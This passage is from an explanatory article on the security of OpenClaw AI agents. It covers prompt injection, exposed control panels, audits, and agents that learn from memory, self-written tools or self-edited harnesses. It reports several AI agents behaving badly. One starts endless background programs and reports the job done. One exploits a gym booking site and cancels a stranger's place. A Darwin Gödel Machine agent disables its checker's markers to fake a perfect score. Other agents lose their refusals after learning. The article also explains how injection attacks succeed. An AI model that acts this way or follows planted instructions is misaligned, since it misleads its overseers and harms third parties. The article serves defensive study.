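In another case, a tester named Alex used guilt to pressure Ash, which had published a post naming him and five other researchers without their consent. He rejected each remedy as inadequate and asked for a larger one. Ash removed the names from its memory files, showed him the changes, and finally agreed to leave the server. It said more than a dozen times that it would stop responding, but each time it replied to the next person who wrote, because it had no way to mute anyone. Its owner then told it to stay, and it agreed immediately.

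Some of the failures look less serious than they sound. A tester told two agents to reply to each other, and they kept going for at least nine days but used only about 60,000 tokens. That would cost about five cents at the price AISI gave for long hacking tests with Claude Opus 4.5. Ash's response to a request to watch a file seems more worrying. It started two background programs with no end condition and reported that the job was done. A real operator might not find such programs for months. Ten emails with attachments of about 10 megabytes each also put one owner's email server out of action.

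The agents resisted other attacks. They refused to help a tester forge an email or to hand over their configuration files, and they rejected a social engineering attempt. One agent noticed when a tester changed their Discord name to match the owner's in a channel the tester and agent had already used, although the paper still lists impersonation as a weakness. Ash made concessions to Alex but would not delete its entire memory file. In general, the agents did better when a request looked suspicious, but the Jarvis case shows that this helps little if a tester can get the same information by politely asking for something else.

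Shapira and colleagues say they did not try to estimate how often agents fail. A single example is enough to prove that a weakness exists, and the study has many. It cannot show that Claude is safer than Kimi in this role, because there were only two Claude agents and the testers did not give every agent the same requests. It also provides little evidence about how agents act without prompting, because people prompted most of the actions and bugs in OpenClaw often stopped scheduled tasks from running.

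People do put agents in group chats, and OpenClaw's own tester did so on the first day. The study therefore reflects how some people use the software, though a defender of OpenClaw could fairly object that the researchers ignored the project's warning about letting several people message one agent.

The study also doesn't show which settings would have helped, because the agents never ran with restrictions on their tools. Requiring approval for commands would probably have saved Ash's email setup if the request had gone to Ash's owner. It would have done less to protect Jarvis's owner, whose details leaked in an ordinary reply. Sandboxing the agents in virtual machines protected the researchers' own computers but didn't keep the emails private.

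### Whether agents should be fully autonomous

Some researchers think full autonomy is unacceptable under any settings. In a 2025 paper, *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues argued that the risks to people increase as they give a system more control. On this view, developers should always make sure a human can step in, however capable the model becomes.

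In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira and colleagues place their agents at level 2 on a scale of autonomy from 0 to 5. A level 2 agent can carry out a well-defined task by itself. A level 3 agent can also recognise when a task is beyond it and hand control back to a human, which their agents could not do reliably. This suggests that telling an agent to use its judgment about when to ask is a poor safeguard, because the agent may not recognise when it should ask.

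The usual reply is that an agent that always asks is of little use. In its announcement of version 2.0, OpenClaw gives the example of a man whose brother wants to know which iPad he bought for their father. The man tells his agent to find the receipt and answer the message. If the harness asked his permission separately to open the mailbox, run the search, read the receipt and send the reply, he would be better off looking it up himself.

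This is a good argument against requiring approval for every step, but it doesn't answer Mitchell and colleagues, who object to full autonomy. An agent that finds the receipt alone and asks once before it sends the message is compatible with both positions. They differ over which actions should need approval. Deletions and payments are easy cases. Messages are harder, because nobody can take back a leaked bank number, yet sending messages is much of what a personal assistant does. If adding them raised the 15 daily approvals in the earlier example to 100, the time spent on approvals would rise from two and a half minutes a day to about 17. Some operators would accept that, but many would not. A developer could reduce that time by having the agent ask only about messages to people it has not written to before, but this would miss a leak to a group the operator is already in.

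Shapira and colleagues were surprised that their agents rarely used the freedom they had, and kept asking for detailed instructions even when told to act on their own. The agents' reluctance may reflect the bugs or the kind of tasks they had. It does not seem to be a fixed trait of the model, so the finding does not necessarily make the dispute less urgent. In August 2026 Willison quoted an OpenClaw agent running Opus 4.6, the model behind Doug and Mira. The agent had found a flaw in a gym's booking site, tested it by cancelling a stranger's place on the waiting list, and then told its operator that he had moved up from fourth to third.

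## Protecting a running agent from outsiders

Agents can have flaws, just like the gym's booking site that the agent exploited in Willison's example. An outsider can plant instructions in something an agent reads, such as an email, or exploit a fault in the harness or in how the operator set it up. A developer can fix a faulty login check, but nobody has yet found a reliable way to make a language model ignore every planted instruction.

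### Prompt injection

Suppose an operator asks an agent to summarise a web page, and the page contains hidden instructions to disclose the information the agent has about the operator. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) uses an example like this to explain indirect prompt injection. The attack is called indirect because the attacker never writes to the agent, and the instructions instead reach it through a web page, document, email or tool result that it opened for a legitimate reason.

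Prompt injection works because the model receives everything as one stretch of text. The harness joins the standing instructions, the operator's message and the web page, and the model produces whatever seems to follow. The harness labels the parts, and AI companies train their models to give the operator's part more weight. But the labels are also text, and the model has only learned a tendency to respect them. Wang and colleagues describe attacks that imitate the labels, so that a passage from a web page looks like part of the operator's conversation. A database can avoid a similar problem by accepting a customer's name through a separate channel whose contents it never runs as a command, but a language model has no such channel.

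Telling the model to ignore every request in what it reads would also stop it from doing useful work. An operator who asks an agent to deal with their mail wants it to act on some of the requests in it, and a message from an attacker can look much like one from a colleague. The model has to judge which requests the operator would want it to follow, and it will sometimes be wrong.

An attacker who sends enough messages is likely to succeed even against a model that rarely obeys them. Suppose a model obeys 1% of hostile messages and an attacker sends 200. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all of them fail is 0.99^200, or about 13%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 87%. With a model that obeyed only 0.1%, that chance would fall to about 18%, but sending 2,000 messages would raise it to about 86%. An attacker who sends one message to each of 200 operators using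 the 1% model also has about an 87% chance of succeeding against at least one of them.

The 1% figure is hypothetical, and real attempts are not independent. An attacker who sends the same message to a model 200 times will probably get similar results each time, so the true chance could be much lower than 87%. It could be higher if the attacker rewrites the message after each failure.

An attack on Cline, an AI coding assistant, began with an injected instruction. According to Krebs on Security (2026), which cites the security company grith.ai, Cline used a Claude coding session to sort problem reports that the public filed on GitHub. On 28 January 2026 an attacker filed a report whose title resembled a performance complaint but contained an instruction to install a package. The attacker then used several other weaknesses to get malicious code into an official Cline update. Thousands of systems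 ended up with an unrequested copy of OpenClaw that had full system access. The injection alone would not have achieved this, so stricter checks on what went into the update might have stopped the attack.

Closed products have the same weakness, because keeping an agent's code secret does not help the model distinguish data from instructions. The security company Trail of Bits found four prompt injection techniques that could extract private Gmail data through the AI assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser.

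### The lethal trifecta

In June 2025 Willison proposed a test for whether prompt injection can lead to stolen data. An agent is vulnerable if it can access private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. He called this combination the "lethal trifecta".

An OpenClaw agent with full access to a mailbox meets all three conditions through that account alone. The mail is private, anyone can send mail to the account, and the agent can reply. Removing the agent's ability to send messages may not be enough to stop data from leaving, because a request for a web page can also carry data.

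An operator can apply this test without predicting what the model will do. If any one of the three is missing, an attacker cannot use a planted instruction to steal private data, however persuasive the instruction is. But removing any of them also makes the assistant less useful. An agent without private data can research a holiday but can't check the dates against the operator's calendar. If it reads nothing from strangers, it can't use the web or most mail. If it has no channel out, it can draft replies, but the operator has to send them.

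An operator could instead split the work between two agents, one that reads the web and one that handles private mail. This works only if the first agent's output never reaches the second, because a summary of a hostile page can include the page's instructions.

Willison's test covers data theft, but a planted instruction can also make an agent delete files or spend money without sending private data off the machine. An agent that passes the test may still need limits on what it can delete or spend.

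### Exposed instances

An attacker does not need to trick the model if the agent's control panel is open. OpenClaw's Gateway has a web interface where the operator reads conversations, changes settings and gives the agent orders. An exposed instance is a copy of OpenClaw whose interface anyone on the internet can reach.

Xakep's *ИИ-агент или угроза?* (2026) traces the early cases to a decision to have the Gateway automatically accept connections that appeared to come from its own computer. Some operators had placed a reverse proxy, a program that receives web traffic and passes it on, in front of the Gateway. If they configured it wrongly, every visitor appeared to be local and got in without a password.

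Jamieson O'Reilly, who founded the security company Dvuln, said a visitor could then see the agent's complete configuration, including every key and token it used, Krebs on Security reports. The visitor could also read months of private messages from every connected chat app, write to the operator's contacts in the operator's name, and alter the agent's replies before the operator saw them. In one case, Xakep reports, O'Reilly found on a public server the details for linking a new device to somebody's Signal account. Anyone who found those details could link a phone and read the account's messages despite Signal's encryption.

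Published counts of exposed instances run from hundreds to hundreds of thousands, mostly because they measure different things at different times. O'Reilly's "hundreds" came from a cursory search. When he checked a few dozen instances by hand, he found eight with no protection. SecurityWeek reports that Censys, a company that scans the internet, identified 21,639 exposed instances on 31 January 2026. That count appears to include every instance Censys could reach, whether or not it required a password.

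Later figures are higher but less precise. In February the security company SecurityScorecard counted "tens of thousands" of exposed and misconfigured copies, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Reveal Six New OpenClaw Vulnerabilities*. SOUL.md's newsletter *The patch shipped today. 40,000 instances are still exposed* (2026) gave the figure of 40,000 in its headline on 12 March. Xakep used "hundreds of thousands" as a heading in May. The number probably grew as more people installed OpenClaw, but a heading is weaker evidence than a dated scan.

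None of these totals shows how many copies a stranger could control. РБК-Україна's *Популярний ШІ може розкрити паролі і листування*, relaying Ars Technica, reports that about 63% of the copies one scan reached had no authentication. If the same share applied to Censys's total, about 13,600 copies were open to anybody, though the two scans may have covered different periods. Most operators were probably not exposed, since even 40,000 copies would be only 8% of the half a million systems that OpenClaw's press page cited in June.

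### Flaws in the Gateway

Attackers could reach the Gateway through the operator's browser even when it was kept off the public internet. In late January 2026, researchers at DepthFirst found a flaw (CVE-2026-25253) that let a malicious website steal the browser's login token for the Gateway. A single click could give the attacker full control of the Gateway and let them run code. According to the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification*, the project fixed the flaw in version 2026.1.29, shortly before it became public on 3 February.

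TechRadar's *OpenClaw has yet another major security flaw* describes "ClawJacked", which researchers at Oasis then found. The flaw let a malicious website guess a Gateway password that a human had chosen, even if the Gateway accepted connections only from the computer it ran on. The project released a fix within 24 hours of learning about it. In March, SOUL.md reported another flaw that let a web page take control of the Gateway, but only with a particular proxy setting. Version 2026.3.11 fixed it.

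In all three cases, the operator only had to visit a web page for the attack to work. A browser runs code from every site its user opens, so a program that accepts connections from that browser needs to check which site started each connection. Any agent with a local control panel has this problem, even if its developer never intends to put the panel online.

Other flaws were types programmers have known for decades. In February the security company Endor Labs reported six, including a missing login check and a flaw that let a file upload reach outside its intended folder. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OpenClaw patched all six.

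OpenClaw also kept passwords and keys in plain text files. SecurityWeek warns that data-stealing malware could take the keys from any copy installed before 1 February 2026. Encrypting the files would help less than it does in a password manager, because an agent that runs unattended must be able to unlock its own keys, and malware running under the same user account can usually unlock them too.

Steinberger writes on the OpenClaw blog that the project has since moved towards replacing secrets with references, so that the secrets do not end up in prompts, logs or transcripts. This makes it harder for a planted instruction to extract a key, but does not stop it from misusing a tool that already has the key.

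### What users and developers have reported

The best-known flaws may not be typical. *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026), a study from York University in Toronto, collected publicly reported security problems. The researchers started with more than 25,000 posts published on 13 Reddit forums between January and July 2026. They kept the 1,218 that two open-weight models both flagged, and human reviewers cut these to 162. The researchers also took the 358 issues labelled as security-related in OpenClaw's GitHub repository and kept 180 that described a concrete concern.

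They then matched each report to one or more entries in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a standard catalogue of software faults. For example, a Reddit post about an open Gateway and plaintext passwords counted as two weaknesses. In total, they found 521 instances of 59 kinds of weakness.

| Category | Instances | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 184 | 35.3% | A control panel with no login |
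| Exposure | 96 | 18.4% | Private chats visible to others |
| Injection | 87 | 16.7% | An email that redirects the agent |
| Execution | 61 | 11.7% | An add-on that runs harmful code |
| Secrets | 35 | 6.7% | Keys in plain text |
| Network | 22 | 4.2% | A service open to the internet |
| Resources | 18 | 3.5% | A loop that wastes paid tokens |
| Monitoring | 18 | 3.5% | No record of what the agent did |

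Access problems appear about twice as often as injection, and the injection category also includes ordinary faults in checking input, which were more common in the GitHub issues. Prompt injection isn't necessarily the smaller danger, though, because a successful injection may leave no sign that anything happened, while an operator can easily notice an open control panel.

Akhond and colleagues stress that these are reports rather than confirmed exploits. Some posts, apparently including one about "900+ exposed Clawdbot gateways", repeat news instead of describing the poster's own experience. Others are first-hand but have little to do with attackers. For example, one user's agent got stuck in a loop overnight and used about two million tokens in six hours.

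The filter may also have missed many relevant reports. The researchers checked 200 posts that both models had rejected and found nothing relevant, but a sample of that size is still compatible with a miss rate of about 1.5%. Among nearly 24,000 rejected posts, that would be up to about 350 missed reports, twice as many as the study kept. The researchers treat their counts as lower bounds.

The 1,787 comments under the 162 posts contained 543 suggestions for making OpenClaw safer. The most common, at 27%, was to restrict what the agent can reach. Isolating the agent accounted for 17%, monitoring it for 14%, and checking add-ons before trusting them for 12%. Protecting passwords, requiring human approval and closing off network access each made up 10%. Nobody tested whether the suggestions worked, so the percentages show only how often commenters made them.

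### The Trail of Bits audit

A professional audit can check faults that a Reddit post only alleges. In September 2026 the OpenClaw blog announced that Trail of Bits had completed a broad audit of its code. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), an AI-generated summary of that post, reports that the auditors searched the code with AI tools and then reviewed the findings themselves. They confirmed 24 vulnerabilities, of which two were high severity, 16 medium, six low and none critical. According to the summary, OpenClaw has fixed everything that needed action, in version 2.0 and in a long-term support release.

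In several of the faults, permissions went wrong partway through a job. An agent might receive a request from someone with limited rights and pass part of the work to another step, which then ran without those limits. In other cases the harness checked one resource and then acted on another, or used two internal names for the same thing and treated them differently. Some long-running tasks kept their access after the operator had withdrawn it. GitLab's *GHSA-275c-xpvc-jgfw* (2026) records a similar fault from July, in which old secrets for the chat apps Slack and Zalo could still work after the operator had replaced them.

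Conditions can change while an agent is running, so its developer should check permissions again immediately before each action, rather than once when the job starts. This is less of a problem for a chatbot that answers one question at a time, because little can change between the check and the answer.

The audit was not fully independent. It was part of OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme, and OpenAI also supports OpenClaw and employs Steinberger. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, each engagement begins in consultation with the project's maintainer. Still, Trail of Bits seems willing to embarrass the project, since it has also publicly described how it bypassed the malicious-skill detector on ClawHub, OpenClaw's add-on site.

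The more important limit is what OpenClaw counts as a vulnerability. According to the GitLab entry, the project trusts logged-in operators, installed plug-ins and intended ways of running commands, unless something crosses a separate boundary such as an approval or the sandbox. This rule is reasonable for ordinary flaws, but a planted instruction that gets an agent to send a file with a tool it already has permission to use may not cross any such boundary. A result of no critical vulnerabilities is therefore good news about the code but little evidence about prompt injection.

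### What each defence stops and costs

| Defence | What it stops | What it does not stop | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the Gateway private and use a long random token | Scanning and password guessing | Prompt injection | Harder to use away from home |
| Install updates promptly | Flaws with a known fix | Undiscovered flaws, prompt injection | Frequent updates that may break something |
| Give the agent its own restricted accounts | Damage outside those accounts | Misuse within them | Separate setup for each service |
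| Remove one part of the lethal trifecta | Theft of private data by prompt injection | Deletion and other damage | Some tasks become impossible |
| Require approval before anything is sent | Leaks that the operator notices | Leaks the operator approves by mistake | Interruptions |
| Keep a log of actions | Nothing directly | Every attack, though a log can reveal one later | Time spent reading it |

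Keeping the Gateway private is the easiest of these, since an ordinary installation already does it. Updating takes more effort, because OpenClaw releases several versions a week, usually with security fixes. heise online's *Constant patching* reports this pace and predicts that it will continue for the foreseeable future. An operator who installs every version also gets the new faults each one introduces, as happened in April's "rough week". The long-term support release should ease this problem, because it received the audit's fixes too.

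Restricting an agent's accounts is probably the most worthwhile defense against prompt injection. One commenter in the York study suggested giving the agent a GitHub token that only allows it to create pull requests, which are proposed changes that somebody else must accept. If a hostile web page takes control of the agent, the worst it can do with that token is propose bad code. The agent can still do most of the work, and the operator doesn't have to approve each step.

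Some developers have tried to make checking easier. Alex Polyakov of the security company Adversa AI gave up on repeated warnings and released SecureClaw, a free tool that audits the settings of an individual copy of OpenClaw, according to SecurityWeek. The tool can only help operators who know they have a problem. James Wilson of the news show *Risky Business* told Krebs on Security that too many people install OpenClaw on a personal device with no isolation.

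Akhond and colleagues conclude that developers should build such defences into the agent and turn them on by default. They think the same advice keeps appearing on Reddit because users are making up for protection that the software lacks. In a post on the OpenClaw blog, however, Steinberger says that hardening has already taken some features away from ordinary users, and that most of it addresses shared-use threats that most of them never face.

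In the same post he says *Agents of Chaos* disabled OpenClaw's guardrails, allowed broad shell access, used no sandbox and then presented the results as what users normally get. His objection is partly fair, because some of the agents had administrator rights. But OpenClaw's defaults for commands and sandboxing are also permissive, so the test was closer to an ordinary installation than he suggests. His argument about shared use also applies less to prompt injection, which can affect a person who has never let anybody else message the agent.

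### Whether public code led to faster repair

Steinberger writes that "being open is why we got safer quickly, in public", and there is some evidence for this. Outside researchers found many of the flaws, and the project often fixed them within days. In the February post *OpenClaw security update*, jcmunera counted more than 40 patched vulnerabilities in 16 days. The project had also recruited O'Reilly, one of its sharpest early critics, as a security adviser. The security company AISLE, which uses AI to look for flaws in open-source code, claims to have become the largest source of OpenClaw's security disclosures.

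But openness also attracted many bad reports. Between 10 January and 30 April 2026 the project received 1,309 reports, about 12 a day, and somebody had to read each one. It published 535 as advisories and closed 746 as invalid. Of the 109 reports labelled critical, it closed 95. Some reports complained only that an agent runs commands, which agents are designed to do. The project made these judgments itself, using its own definition of a vulnerability, so an outsider might have accepted a few more.

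OpenClaw was able to do that because it was famous. Nvidia contributed engineers, Tencent provided full-time maintainers, and OpenAI gave it access to models and a tool for finding flaws. A hobbyist who publishes an agent with 50 users exposes the code just as much but gets none of this help.

Results from the wider audit programme suggest that flaws are easier to find than to fix. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports hundreds of bugs across 19 open-source projects in the first week. By 25 October the programme had 1,995 findings across 68 projects, of which 1,316 were still unfixed, according to Exame's *OpenAI acelera busca por falhas, mas correções viram gargalo da defesa* (2026). Some of those findings may turn out to be minor. Fixes can also introduce new faults. Trail of Bits found that more than 130 accepted changes had introduced 21 faults, though none of these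 weakened a security protection.

A fair test of Steinberger's claim would compare how quickly OpenClaw and a similarly popular closed agent fix reported security flaws. Nobody seems to have done this. The available evidence shows that public code and a large, well-funded team can produce quick fixes, but it doesn't show which mattered more.

A fix also protects operators only once they install it. Meanwhile, attackers can learn from the published fix where the old flaw was. A copy of OpenClaw installed in January 2026 and never updated would still have the flaw that DepthFirst found, along with the hundreds that the project has since disclosed.

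## Letting the agent learn from experience

An update from a project changes every copy of an agent in the same way, and the developers can test it before they publish it. An agent that learns also changes between updates, and each copy changes differently depending on what its operator asks for and what it reads. The operator may therefore be the only person who can notice if a copy gets worse.

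Operators accept this because an agent that remembers nothing repeats its mistakes. OpenClaw's *Memory architecture*, a design page from July 2026, gives the example of a software build that fails the same way in three separate sessions. The harness saves the workaround and supplies it the next time the build fails. Learning also reduces how much operators have to supervise the agent. An operator who has told the agent once that they never take calls before ten no longer has to check every invitation. But if they stop checking, they will not notice if the agent has stored the wrong time.

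How easily an operator can inspect or undo a lesson depends on whether the agent stored it as text, as code or in the model's weights.

| Where the lesson is stored | What changes | Who can inspect it | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Notes and instruction files | Anyone who can open the file | Delete the line or restore an earlier copy |
| Code | Skills, tools or the harness itself | Anyone who can read the code | Delete the skill or restore an earlier version |
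| Weights | The model's parameters | Nobody directly, so the operator has to test the model's behaviour | Restore an earlier copy of the weights, which also removes everything learned since |

### Notes and instruction files

The characters in *Generative Agents* (Park et al., 2023) had more memories than fit in the model's context window, a problem that affects any agent with a long history. Summarising all the memories led to bland answers, so the harness instead scored each memory against the current situation and pasted only the highest-scoring ones into the prompt.

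The score adds up recency, importance and relevance. Recency starts at 1 and falls by 0.5% for every hour of game time since the harness last retrieved the memory. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the model gives when the harness saves the memory. In the paper, cleaning a room got a 2 and asking a crush on a date got an 8. Relevance measures how close the memory is in meaning to the current situation. A language model turns the text of each into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the harness takes the cosine of the angle between the two lists. The harness rescales each measure so that the lowest value among the memories becomes 0 and the highest 1, then adds the three with equal weight.

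Suppose an operator asks their agent to book dinner with their sister, and the agent has three memories. The figures are invented, and each arrow shows the rescaling.

| Memory | Hours since last retrieved | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sister is allergic to shellfish | 400 | 0.13 → 0 | 9 → 1 | 0.80 → 1 | 2.00 |
| The operator enjoyed an Italian restaurant | 48 | 0.79 → 0.76 | 3 → 0.25 | 0.50 → 0.50 | 1.51 |
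| The operator asked about the weather | 1 | 0.995 → 1 | 1 → 0 | 0.20 → 0 | 1.00 |

If the prompt has room for two memories, the harness includes the allergy and the restaurant. The allergy ranks first even though the agent has not used that memory for more than two weeks. But that ranking depends on a rating the model gave without any information about the dinner. If the model had rated the allergy 2 instead of 9, the restaurant would have ranked first, with a score of 2.26 to the allergy's 1.50, and a prompt with room for only one memory would have left the allergy out.

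Most retrieval-based memory systems still use this scheme, according to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026). OpenClaw's version multiplies the three measures instead of adding them, so a memory with no relevance cannot score well just because it is recent, as the weather question did. Recency also decays more slowly in OpenClaw, halving every 30 days, compared with just under six days of game time for Park and colleagues' characters.

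The characters also drew conclusions from their memories two or three times a day. The harness gave the model the 100 latest memories, prompted it for questions they could answer, retrieved memories relevant to each question, and saved the model's conclusions as new memories. Before drawing such conclusions, a character named Klaus chose to spend an hour with a neighbour he kept passing in his dormitory, but afterwards he chose a fellow researcher. These conclusions make an agent more useful, but they are the model's guesses, and the harness later retrieves them alongside memories of things that actually happened.

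OpenClaw keeps its memory in plain files. According to OpenClaw's *Memory overview*, MEMORY.md holds lasting facts and decisions, and USER.md holds the operator's preferences, worded as instructions. The harness puts both into the prompt at the start of a session. The agent also writes dated notes as it works. A background job called dreaming, which is on by default, selects notes to merge into MEMORY.md, favouring those that have repeatedly come up in searches. It records the changes in DREAMS.md for the operator to read.

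To undo a lesson, the operator can delete its line in MEMORY.md or restore the earlier version of the file, which the harness saves at each rewrite. They may also have to delete the dated note the lesson came from, since dreaming could presumably select it again.

A saved note does not force the model to do anything. OpenClaw warns that memory can record an approval rule but "does not enforce policy". If Summer Yue's instruction to wait had been in MEMORY.md, it would probably have survived compaction, but the model could still have ignored it.

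Other files tell the agent how to behave, and an agent that edits them changes its instructions for every later session. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* describes one of them, SOUL.md, as setting the agent's personality and values. Hugging Face's *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson*, a user's account, lists seven files of instructions and memory, including SOUL.md, and reports that the agent updated all of them on its own.

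OpenClaw's July design page lists AGENTS.md and the other instruction files as written by humans only. It is unclear how strictly the harness enforces this, because the same page treats any process that can edit the workspace as already in control of it. An operator who wants to be sure could keep these files under version control and check for edits they did not make.

### Skills and tools the agent writes

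*Voyager*, a 2023 paper, introduced the design now usual for agents that learn by writing code. Its agent played Minecraft. GPT-4 wrote a short program for a task, the harness ran it, and GPT-4 used any errors to correct it. Once the program worked, the harness saved it in a library with a description, so that later programs could call it.

Current open-source agents apply the same idea to ordinary computer work. Nous Research's Hermes Agent writes its own skills. Bau Lab reports that its OpenClaw agents install the tools they need, fix bugs they find and document what they learn. Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools during a programming task, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026).

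A tool that an agent saves can be safe for the task it was written for but dangerous when reused in another. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) gave agents 25 pairs of similar tasks. In one pair, the agent first had to unpack an ordinary archive into a folder, and could save a tool for doing so. The second task was to unpack an archive that might contain a file whose path led outside the folder. If the agent reused a tool that did not check paths, the tool could overwrite a file elsewhere on the computer.

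Across eight models, the agents handled the second task unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. This rate does not apply to self-written tools in general, because the researchers built each pair of tasks around a known type of flaw and had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judge the results. In 34.5% of cases, the saved tool itself was flawed. In another 31%, the tool was sound, but the agent used it without a check that the new task needed. An operator who read every tool before the agent saved it could have caught the flawed ones but would have had no reason to reject the others.

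### An agent that rewrote its own harness

An agent can also rewrite the program that runs it. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that changes its own code only when it can prove that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced them with tests.

Their system started with one simple coding agent and kept an archive of its descendants. In each round it picked an agent from the archive, usually one with a high score and few descendants. That agent examined the logs of its own attempts at programming tasks, proposed a new feature and wrote it into its own code. The system tested the new version and added it to the archive if it could still edit code.

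After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the problems on SWE-bench, a set of real programming tasks, up from 20%. The model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stayed the same, so the whole gain came from changes to the harness. For instance, the agent gave itself a way to replace a few words in a file instead of overwriting all of it, and began making several attempts at a task and choosing the best. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original harness solved 19% and the evolved one 59.5%. The original was deliberately basic, which left a lot of room for improvement. A run took about two weeks and cost enough in model fees to deter most hobbyists.

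The agent gamed its evaluation when the researchers set the system a different goal, which was to evolve an agent that did not fake tool calls. In long sessions, the model sometimes wrote a fake record of a tool call as ordinary text, including passing results for tests it had never run. That text became part of its context, so it later treated its untested code as tested. To detect fakes, the harness added special markers to the record whenever a tool really ran, and a separate program looked for those markers in the model's own writing, where they could only be imitations.

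One agent got a perfect score after only two rounds of changes without solving the problem of fake tool calls. It had stopped the harness from adding the markers, despite an instruction not to change them, so the checking program found no imitations. Another agent scored 1.67 out of 2 without cheating, partly by deleting fake tool calls from the output.

Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* explains that the researchers caught this because the archive recorded every change to the code. The company, which took part in the work, calls this case easy to detect, but a hobbyist might have missed it. A comment in the new code describes the change as a switch to a "structured format instead of text markers", which looks like routine tidying, so the perfect score was probably a better reason for suspicion than the code.

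In this experiment, Zhang and colleagues hid the checking program from the agent, but the agent could still change the markers. They found that this sort of gaming was more common when the checking program was not hidden. A developer who lets an agent edit its own harness should therefore keep the tests, and the evidence they depend on, where the agent cannot change them.

### Training the model on live use

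Changing the model's weights usually involves reinforcement learning. A program tries actions, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its weights so that the actions that earned more reward become more likely. Hobbyists have long done this in simulators such as Gym, a free toolkit that OpenAI released in 2016. In one standard exercise, the program pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole and earns a point for every step the pole stays up. It can drop the pole thousands of times without harm while it learns.

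*OpenForgeRL* (2026) describes a similar approach for current agents, in which models train on prepared tasks, such as reading email or updating a helpdesk ticket, inside harnesses like OpenClaw and ZeroClaw. The training requires eight Nvidia B200 data-centre processors, but mistakes affect only a practice environment, and the developer can test the finished model before anyone uses it.

*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) removes the practice stage and trains the model on an agent's ordinary conversations while people are using the agent. The model runs on a server, which receives each message from the operator's agent. A second model rates each of the agent's actions by what happened next. For example, an operator who asks again was probably dissatisfied, and a passing test suggests success. The second model rates each action several times, and the majority rating becomes a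 reward of +1, 0 or −1.

Some replies also explain what was wrong, for example "you should have checked the file first". The judge turns each explanation into a short hint. The system calculates how likely the model would have been to choose each word if it had seen the hint, and trains the model towards those choices. In the experiments on personal agents, the system updated the model's weights after every 16 examples.

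In those experiments, a language model played the users. A student wanted homework answers that did not look AI-written, a teaching assistant wanted detailed marking, and a teacher wanted friendly comments. The researchers counted how many sessions it took before the agent's first reply suited the user three times in a row. They compared their system with Mem0 and Cognee, which store lessons outside the model's weights.

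| | OpenClaw-RL | Mem0 | Cognee |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model shared by all three users | 10.3 sessions | 14.5 | 14.9 |
| A separate model for each user | 15.0 sessions | 15.1 | 15.1 |

Training the weights was therefore hardly faster than keeping notes for an operator with their own model, and it was slower for the student (19.2 sessions, against 13.4 with Mem0). Unlike trained weights, notes take up space in the prompt, but an operator can read and delete them, so on these results they look like the better choice for most individuals.

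The clear gain came from sharing a model, but sharing also lets one person's reactions change how the model responds to its other users. If someone else runs the server, they also receive the conversations.

The reward depends largely on whether the user seems satisfied, which is not always a good guide to what an agent should do. The student in the experiment rewarded the model for hiding the use of AI in homework. An operator who gets annoyed whenever the agent refuses could unintentionally train it to refuse less.

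### Evidence that learning can erode safety

Shao and colleagues use "misevolution" for cases in which an agent's own learning makes it behave harmfully, with no attacker involved. In their clearest example, an agent built on the open-weight model Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through ordinary bug-fixing tasks three times and saved helpful strategies to its memory. It refused 99.4% of requests for malicious code before it had any memories and 54.4% afterwards, although the model's weights had not changed.

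The agent produced what was asked for in 20.6% of cases, up from 0.6%. This is a large increase in harm, but the fall in refusals overstates it because the agent apparently neither refused nor succeeded in the remaining quarter of cases. Shao and colleagues suspect that the agent relied on its experience without thinking critically about the new request. That seems plausible, since notes about how to finish programming tasks may make the model more likely to finish the next one.

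An agent can also learn to pursue the wrong goal from its memories. The researchers wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each had a history in which one kind of response had received good feedback, followed by a new request for which that response was wrong. In one, a medical agent that had received good feedback for reassuring people told a user who had been shot to breathe deeply. The seven models tested acted unsafely in 71.8% of cases on average, and in none when they had no memories. The researchers designed these histories to mislead, so the percentage is not a reliable estimate of how often real histories would lead to unsafe actions.

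They also ran a customer service agent through 100 simulated conversations, testing it after every ten. Its safety was stable until about the 60th conversation, then suddenly fell sharply. Shortly before the drop, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn high ratings. The experiment covered only one agent in one scenario, with ten test questions, but it suggests that a single experience can be enough to make an agent much less safe.

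The decline was more gradual when models trained themselves. In one method, a model sets itself programming problems and learns from solving them. The model's safety fell steadily over 200 training steps, although the problems contained nothing explicitly harmful. An agent trained to operate a computer stopped refusing harmful instructions and began clicking on phishing sites it had previously avoided.

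An automatic search for a better way to organise an agent's work had a similar effect. The version that scored best on programming tasks made three attempts at each task and selected one. It refused 5.6% of requests for malicious code, compared with 36.3% for the original, because the selection step tended to pick the most detailed answer, and the most detailed malicious program was also the most harmful.

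All of these results, like those on the Darwin Gödel Machine and OpenClaw-RL, come from laboratory set-ups, and none documents an agent in public use becoming less safe as it learned. The absence of reported cases is weak evidence that misevolution is rare, because an operator would need to test the agent before and after it learns to notice that it refuses less. The evidence from real use concerns memory quality. OpenClaw's design page refers to audits of always-on agents which found that the great majority of automatically saved memories were clutter, such as repeated system messages and facts that the agent had recalled and then saved again.

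### Memory poisoning

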